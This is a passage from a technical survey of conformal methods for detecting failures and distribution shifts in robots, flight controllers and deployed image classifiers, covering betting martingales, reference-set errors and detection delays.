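Balanced accuracy combines missed failures and false alarms, which makes it hard to tell whether the false-alarm bound held. For π0, the two can be roughly separated using the overall accuracy, which Park and colleagues also report. If π0 succeeded equally often on seen and unseen tasks, the false-alarm rate was about 5 to 7% on both, well below the target, and the detector missed about 15 to 18% of failures. The result for π0.5 in simulation is worse. A balanced accuracy of 71.3% on unseen tasks means that the miss rate and the false-alarm rate add up to 57 percentage points, so the detector either missed at least 37% of failures or exceeded the average false-alarm target of 20%.

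In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) try to make the calibration runs resemble later use. They add distracting objects to the scene or reword the instruction, run the robot again, and include these runs when they train the detector and set its threshold. On a real arm running π0, this raised the average F1 score, which rewards catching failures and penalises false alarms, from 0.41 to 0.54. Changing only the calibration runs raised it to 0.45. These averages cover values of α from 0.1 to 0.9, many of which no one would use in practice.

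A constant alarm would have scored 0.73 in the same test, partly because constant alarms tend to get high F1 scores when more than half the runs fail. On a second model, the detector scored only slightly higher than the constant alarm, 0.81 to 0.77. The altered runs may be closer to real conditions than the original ones, but Rajaprakash and colleagues don't assume that the two are exchangeable, so the improvement comes without a guarantee.

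### When the alarm changes what happens next

*SAFE* argues that a missed failure can be much more catastrophic than a false alarm, yet the detectors for robot arms bound the false alarm rate. One likely reason is that successes are easier to collect. If a robot fails once in a hundred runs, collecting 50 failures takes about 5,000 runs, and more as the robot improves. Failures are easier to collect in simulation, but then the guarantee depends on how realistic the simulator is. Park and colleagues' detector already needs failed runs for training, so a team could set some aside to bound the miss rate on familiar tasks too.

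Acting on alarms also changes the records. Luo and colleagues define a dangerous situation as one that would become unsafe without a warning. Once a pilot aborts, nobody learns whether the alarm was right, so false alarms can't be counted. Suppose 1,000 runs are heading for failure and the monitor catches 900. If every abort succeeds, only the 100 missed failures are recorded as failures. A team that recalibrated on these would be using only the failures that looked safest, and the monitor would then sound the alarm on far more safe runs. Pilots may also fly more boldly because they trust the monitor. Luo and colleagues leave the effect of warnings on behaviour to future work, and Feldman and colleagues propose that the flight monitor include models of how pilots react.

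The same difficulty arises when a program responds to the alarm. In the quadcopter study that introduced the nearest-neighbour method, Feldman and colleagues had a person stop simulated flights that looked unsafe, and calibrated on those stopping points. In one simulation, the original controller crashed in 52% of flights. With 25 recorded crashes and α = 0.2, the system stopped flights that triggered the alarm, and none of 50 test flights crashed. They also built a backup mode that steers the drone towards earlier safe states when its planned path enters the suspected region, and report that it made real flights safer. But the miss bound applies to the original controller, and a drone in backup mode can reach states that controller would never have visited and fail there in ways the 25 crashes don't represent.

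*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) uses conformal bounds to override a controller. In a simulated F-16, a controller trained by trial and error adjusts the throttle to hold a target airspeed. At each step, a linear formula predicts the next airspeed, and conformal prediction puts an interval around that prediction, with α = 0.3. The override looks six steps ahead and chooses a throttle setting for which even the worst case in the interval meets the airspeed requirement. If no setting does, it chooses the one with the largest margin.

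Each version ran 20 times in each set of conditions. In normal flight, all runs met the requirement. The hardest conditions combined a different aerodynamic model, a limited throttle, noisy sensors, delays and a sudden change of target speed. In those conditions, 12 of 20 runs met the requirement without an override, 15 with a simple limit on how fast the throttle can change, and 19 with the conformal override. The improvement from 12 to 19 is unlikely to be due to chance, but a difference at least as large as the one between 15 and 19 would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

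For these tests, Beirami and Islam's theory doesn't support their claim that the override provides a strong probabilistic safety guarantee under distribution shift. They calibrated the interval only for one step ahead, in normal conditions with the original controller in charge, but the override uses it over six steps in conditions the calibration never included. The override also made the aircraft slower to settle after a change of target speed in normal flight, taking 6.3 seconds compared with 2.3 seconds without it.

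## A monitor that waits for the data to change at an unknown time

The alarms for pilots and robot arms evaluate one run at a time, but a camera that feeds a classifier all day has no separate runs. The classifier may work normally for thousands of images before the lens degrades, and nobody labels the images. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) simulates this case with a stream of up to 8,000 clean ImageNet photographs followed by severely damaged ones. The engineer wants an alarm that sounds soon after the damage begins and can run for as long as the camera does.

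An alarm that sounds whenever a conformal p-value is 0.01 or lower is unsuitable because it would go off falsely on about one in every 100 normal images. Leong's sliding-window test for text classifiers has a milder form of this problem, because its alarm level came from unchanged streams of limited length, and a longer stream is more likely to cross that level by chance. In 2003, Vladimir Vovk, Ilia Nouretdinov and Alexander Gammerman proposed the conformal test martingale, a test of exchangeability that can run without a time limit.

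### Fair bets and a limit on winnings

The test is a running bet against the claim that nothing has changed.

1. Give each new image a score that needs no label. Liu and colleagues use the entropy of the network's probabilities, which is high when the network is unsure.
2. Turn the score into a conformal p-value, here the share of reference scores that lie below it. An unusually uncertain image gets a p-value near 1, and an unusually confident one gets a p-value near 0.
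3. Start with 1 unit of money. Before each image, choose a bet η between −2 and 2, using only earlier p-values. After the image, multiply the money by 1 + η(p − 1/2).
4. Raise the alarm when the money reaches 1/α, where α is now the accepted probability of ever raising a false alarm.

The multiplier exceeds 1 when η is positive and p is above 1/2, or when η is negative and p is below 1/2. If the data have not changed, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 1/2, so the multiplier averages exactly 1 whatever the bet. The wealth is then a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value, and no betting strategy can be expected to increase it.

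At α = 0.01, the alarm sounds when the money reaches 100. Suppose the lens degrades and every p-value is 0.9. With η = 1, each image multiplies the money by 1.4, so it is 79 after 13 images and the alarm sounds at the 14th, when it reaches 111. With the largest bet, η = 2, each image multiplies the money by 1.8 and the alarm sounds at the 8th.

Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits the probability of a false alarm. Suppose the gambler stops playing as soon as the money reaches 100. Every bet was fair, so the average holding, over all the ways the stream could turn out, is still at most 1. If the money reaches 100 with probability q, that average is at least 100q, so q is at most 1%. This holds for a stream of any length, even if the engineer checks the total after every image.

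Because η can be negative, the test also reacts when the network becomes more confident than usual. Set size would give the wrong signal in that case, as it did in Lee's supply-chain tasks.

### When the new images join the reference pool

The fairness argument needs p-values that are independent and uniformly distributed. The standard version gets them by ranking each new score among all the scores so far, including itself, and breaking ties at random. Under exchangeability, the new score's rank doesn't depend on how the earlier scores ranked among themselves, so each p-value is independent of the earlier ones.

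After a change, however, the changed images enter the list too. Suppose 300 normal images came first and every damaged image scores higher than all of them. The first damaged image gets a p-value near 1. Once 300 damaged images have arrived, the next one ranks above all the normal scores but only about half of the damaged ones, so its p-value averages 0.75. After 2,700 damaged images, the average is 0.55, and further bets gain little. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) call this test-time contamination in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*. In their simulation, the p-values jumped when the change came at step 300, then drifted back towards 1/2.

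The standard test can miss a change that happens soon after deployment. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas ran the test 50 times on a classifier whose data had such a change in its mix of labels. The test detected it in only a small fraction of runs, even though the change lowered accuracy by more than 10%. The test did even worse when the change was present from the start.

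### The error in a fixed reference set

A monitor that ranks every new score against the same n scores from the normal period, and never adds to them, will eventually raise a false alarm, because a sample of n scores is always slightly off. A typical set of 100 reference scores gives later normal images an average p-value of about 0.53 or 0.47 instead of 0.50. This error is the same for every image, so a bettor who finds it can win steadily although nothing has changed. By a rough calculation, the best bettor's money reaches 100 after about 900 normal images with 100 reference scores, and after about 9,000 with 1,000 reference scores.

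Shaer and colleagues tax each bet to cancel this advantage. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of reference scores below any value differs from the true share by at most

w = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The multiplier becomes 1 + c(η(p − 1/2) − |η|w), where the constant c keeps the multiplier between 0 and 2. The money now grows systematically only if the average p-value is more than w away from 1/2. At δ = 0.1, w is 0.12 for 100 reference scores, 0.055 for 500 and 0.019 for 4,000. Damage that moves the average p-value from 0.5 to 0.6 is therefore undetectable with 100 scores, however long it lasts, but detectable with 500. This is consistent with the experiments on damaged ImageNet photographs, where the taxed version beat the standard one once the reference set held about 500 images.

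The guarantee does not hold for a share δ of reference sets, so the overall probability of a false alarm is at most α + (1 − α)δ. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, that is 14.5%. The bound is loose in practice, and the adjusted detectors in Liu and colleagues' tests had false-alarm rates below 5%.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, remove the extra term by working out exactly how the repeated comparisons depend on each other. The n reference scores divide the number line into n + 1 gaps. With nine scores, the first new image falls into each of the ten gaps with probability 1/10. If it lands in the top gap, that gap is probably wide, and the second image lands there with probability 2/11. In general, image t falls into a gap with probability

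(1 + number of earlier new images in that gap)/(n + t).

The detector bets against these probabilities instead of a uniform distribution, so an unlucky reference set brings no expected profit and the overall false-alarm probability is at most α. This guarantee averages over reference sets, whereas Shaer and colleagues' guarantee holds separately for each set that is not unlucky.

The exact version also has a drawback. Kuang and Xia's formula shows that if the change is present from the first image, the average signal shrinks by a factor of about n/(n + t) after t images. A growing pool weakens the signal at the same rate, because in both cases the changed images alter the baseline for judging later ones. Even so, Kuang and Xia's detector reached 80% detection sooner than the taxed one in all of Shaer and colleagues' simulated settings.

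### Changes that leave the average at 1/2

The bets so far depend on the average p-value. If the damage makes some photographs look clearer to the network and others more confusing, in equal measure, the p-values pile up near 0 and 1, their average stays at 1/2, and the bets earn nothing. Kuang and Xia add a second bet on how far p is from the middle, measured by |2p − 1| − 1/2. When scores follow a bell curve whose spread doubles, the average of this quantity rises from 0 to about 0.2, while the ordinary bet gets no signal. The taxed detector almost never raised an alarm on such symmetric changes within the period they studied.

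Half the starting money can go on each kind of bet. The combined total is never less than half of what the better bet would have made alone, so at α = 0.01 that bet needs to reach 200 at worst, instead of 100. The open-source library MAPIE offers a similar choice in *Online martingale exchangeability tests for a deployed classifier*. One strategy reacts mainly to one-sided changes. The other estimates the whole distribution of p-values, which catches more kinds of change but needs a warm-up period.

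### What a long quiet period costs

A gambler can lose nearly everything in a fair game, since winning 50% and then losing 50% leaves only 75% of the money. With η fixed at 1 and evenly spread p-values, the typical loss is about 4.4% per image. After 4,000 normal images, the gambler would need about 550 p-values of 0.9 to reach 100, compared with 14 at the start.

Real detectors bet more cautiously. Shaer and colleagues adjust η after every image with an online learning rule and set it to zero whenever it falls below 0.1. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, the scores came from a bell curve whose mean shifted by one standard deviation. The median delay of Shaer and colleagues' detector was 24 observations when the change came immediately and 216 when it came after 4,000 normal observations. The learning rule aims to match the best constant bet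 in hindsight, and after a long period without change, every constant bet would have done poorly.

Liu and colleagues divide the single unit of starting money among many gamblers, one for each possible starting time. Each holds cash until its turn, then starts betting with no memory of earlier images. The gambler who starts at step s receives

ln 2 × (1/ln(s+1) − 1/ln(s+2)).

These shares add up to 1, so the total is still a fair game and the limit on false alarms still holds. The gambler who starts right after 4,000 normal images has only about 2.5 millionths of a unit, but has lost none of it. If the p-values are then 0.9 and η = 1, that gambler alone brings the total to 100 after a little over 50 images. Doubling the number of normal images would add only two or three images to this delay.

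The method also replaces the fixed learning rule with a weighted average over all possible bets, so users no longer have to choose the older detector's settings. However, it needs more computation. Even the fast version's running time slightly more than quadruples when the stream doubles in length, and the longest stream in the paper's timing test had 12,000 steps. On a camera that records 12,000 images a day, the monitor would have to be restarted or simplified within days.

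### Delays on damaged photographs

Liu and colleagues ran the image test on a ViT-B/16 classifier with 15 kinds of damage, all at the highest severity. With 1,000 reference images and 8,000 clean images before the damage, the new detector's median delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for the taxed detector. It caught 82% of the changes within 100 images, and neither older detector caught any that quickly. Across reference sets of different sizes, it was 3.4 to 5.3 times faster after 8,000 clean images. In the simulations, it was 2.0 to 4.2 times faster after 4,000 normal scores.

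The monitor's advantage depends on how many clean images come before the damage. With 1,000 reference images, the older detectors were ahead when the damage came after only 125 of them, because they place no bets during a warm-up period and so had lost nothing. Digital damage was the hardest for every method to detect and showed the smallest gains.

These changes are sudden and severe, which makes them easier to detect. A lens that gathers dirt over weeks would cause only mild damage at first. The researchers also simulated gradual drift, and the new detector's delay again depended little on the length of the quiet period. Their theory, however, covers only a change to one fixed new distribution, and it requires that the change move the average p-value by more than w. No version of this test can detect damage that leaves the entropies unchanged, for instance because the network becomes wrong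 without becoming less sure.

### How much delay is unavoidable

Liu and colleagues prove that if the probability of ever raising a false alarm must stay below α, the detection delay must grow with the logarithm of the length of the quiet period before the change, even for a detector that knows both distributions exactly. A longer quiet period creates more chances for a false alarm, so the detector needs more evidence before it signals a change.

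Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, reach the same rate with a growing reference pool. They show that the standard test can need a delay proportional to the length of the quiet period, T, and that restarting the bets cuts it to about ln T divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily one can tell the new data from the old. For a bell curve whose mean moves by 1.2 standard deviations, the divergence is 0.72, so doubling T adds about one observation to the delay. Contamination matters less here because the pool is already mostly normal data when a late change occurs. Their optimality result is for changes that come ever later, so it doesn't help with a camera that fails in its first hour.

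If occasional false alarms are acceptable, an engineer can instead control the average time until one occurs. The detection delay then no longer has to grow with T. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's version, when set to average at least 10,000 images before a false alarm, also keeps the probability of a false alarm within the first 1,000 images at or below 10%. Over an endless stream, however, a false alarm is certain to occur eventually. This approach suits a camera that a technician can check in five minutes better than a production line that stops at every alarm.

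### Changes that do no harm

An alarm for any change will also sound for harmless ones. For example, if a park camera records more dogs and fewer foxes in spring, and the classifier is better at recognizing dogs, the data has changed but accuracy has improved. Monitoring harm directly requires labels.

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that bets on the errors themselves. If the accepted miss rate is 10%, the monitor multiplies its money by 1 + λ(miss − 0.1) after each true answer arrives, where miss is 1 or 0 and λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 2, a miss multiplies the money by 2.8 and a hit by 0.8. The average multiplier is exactly 1 if 10% of the sets miss, and below 1 if fewer do. The limit on false alarms therefore holds however the data change, as long as the miss rate stays at or below 10%. If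 30% miss, the money typically reaches 100 after about 30 images.

All 30 need labels promptly, because the test assumes that the true answer follows each decision. Timans and colleagues run one such bet for every threshold the system might use and keep a list of the thresholds that no bet has yet ruled out. As the list shrinks, fewer thresholds still work, and if it becomes empty, the model itself needs replacing. The limit on false alarms holds for each threshold separately, so it doesn't cover a system that keeps switching to whichever threshold looks best.

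*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) is designed to ignore changes that reweighting can correct for and raise an alarm for the rest. It runs two martingales side by side. One uses only the inputs and needs no labels. The other scores the error of each prediction, so it does need labels. When the first signals a change, the system starts to estimate weights, as in weighted conformal prediction, and applies them to the second martingale's conformal p-values.

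If only the input monitor reacts, the system treats the change as benign. If both react, the inputs have moved too far for the weights to correct. If only the error monitor reacts, the relation between input and answer has probably changed. This last diagnosis could be wrong, because the input monitor may be slow or unable to detect the change.

Prinster and colleagues shifted survey data about medical spending in a way that made prediction easier, and coverage rose. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm anyway, but the weighted one did not, and the prediction intervals became narrower. On small photographs with mild brightness damage, again only the ordinary martingale raised an alarm. At the strongest damage, with 30% of the photographs still clean, both did.

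The method's main weakness is its reliance on estimated weights. The martingale jointly tests whether the relation between input and answer is unchanged and whether the weights are right, so bad weights can trigger an alarm when nothing harmful has happened. Leong's text classifiers showed how easily such estimates fail with long embeddings. Prinster and colleagues also had to correct their theory after a counterexample with three observations disproved their earlier claim that the p-values are independent for a broader class of shifts. The correction adds a condition that covariate shift satisfies automatically, so their experiments remain valid.

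They also compared how quickly the monitors detected a change in the relation between input and answer. The table gives the average number of observations before the alarm. In the middle two columns, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, and in the last two, the average time to a false alarm is 20,000 observations. The error-rate monitors are those of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which bet on misses.

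| Data | Weighted martingale, 1% | Error-rate monitor, 1% | Weighted martingale, 20,000 | Error-rate monitor, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

With the strict limit on false alarms, the martingale was three to almost five times faster than the error-rate monitor, probably in part because it uses the size of each error as well as whether the set missed. With the looser limit, it was clearly faster only on the superconductor data. Prinster and colleagues claim a significant advantage in general at the looser limit, but the bike results do not support this. The advantage of the error-rate monitor is that its alarm specifically means the miss rate exceeds the accepted level.

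Vovk's *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) separates the evidence in another way, for classification with known labels. It multiplies two martingales, one that tests for a change in how often each label occurs and one that tests for a change in what the inputs with a given label look like. The engineer can then see which of the two grew.

### Next to a method that adjusts

Timans and colleagues point out that online updating methods such as ACI use the same evidence as their monitor. ACI uses it to change the size of the next set, while the monitor uses it to decide whether to raise an alarm. ACI can therefore adapt to a damaged lens without alerting an operator to clean it. DtACI adapted in this way to Kasa and colleagues' damaged photographs. The monitor reports the change but leaves the threshold where it was, so the sets keep missing the correct answer until somebody acts.

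A monitor can run alongside ACI if it bets on the misses of a second, fixed threshold that the system computes but does not use. Once ACI has adapted, its own sets miss about 10% of the time again, so a monitor that bets on those misses detects nothing wrong. A label-free monitor of the entropies doesn't have this problem, because ACI changes the threshold but not the network's probabilities. After each alarm, the engineer recalibrates and starts a new bet against a new reference set. Each restart has its own probability α of a false alarm, so over ten restarts at α = 0.01 the probability of at least one false alarm can approach 10%.
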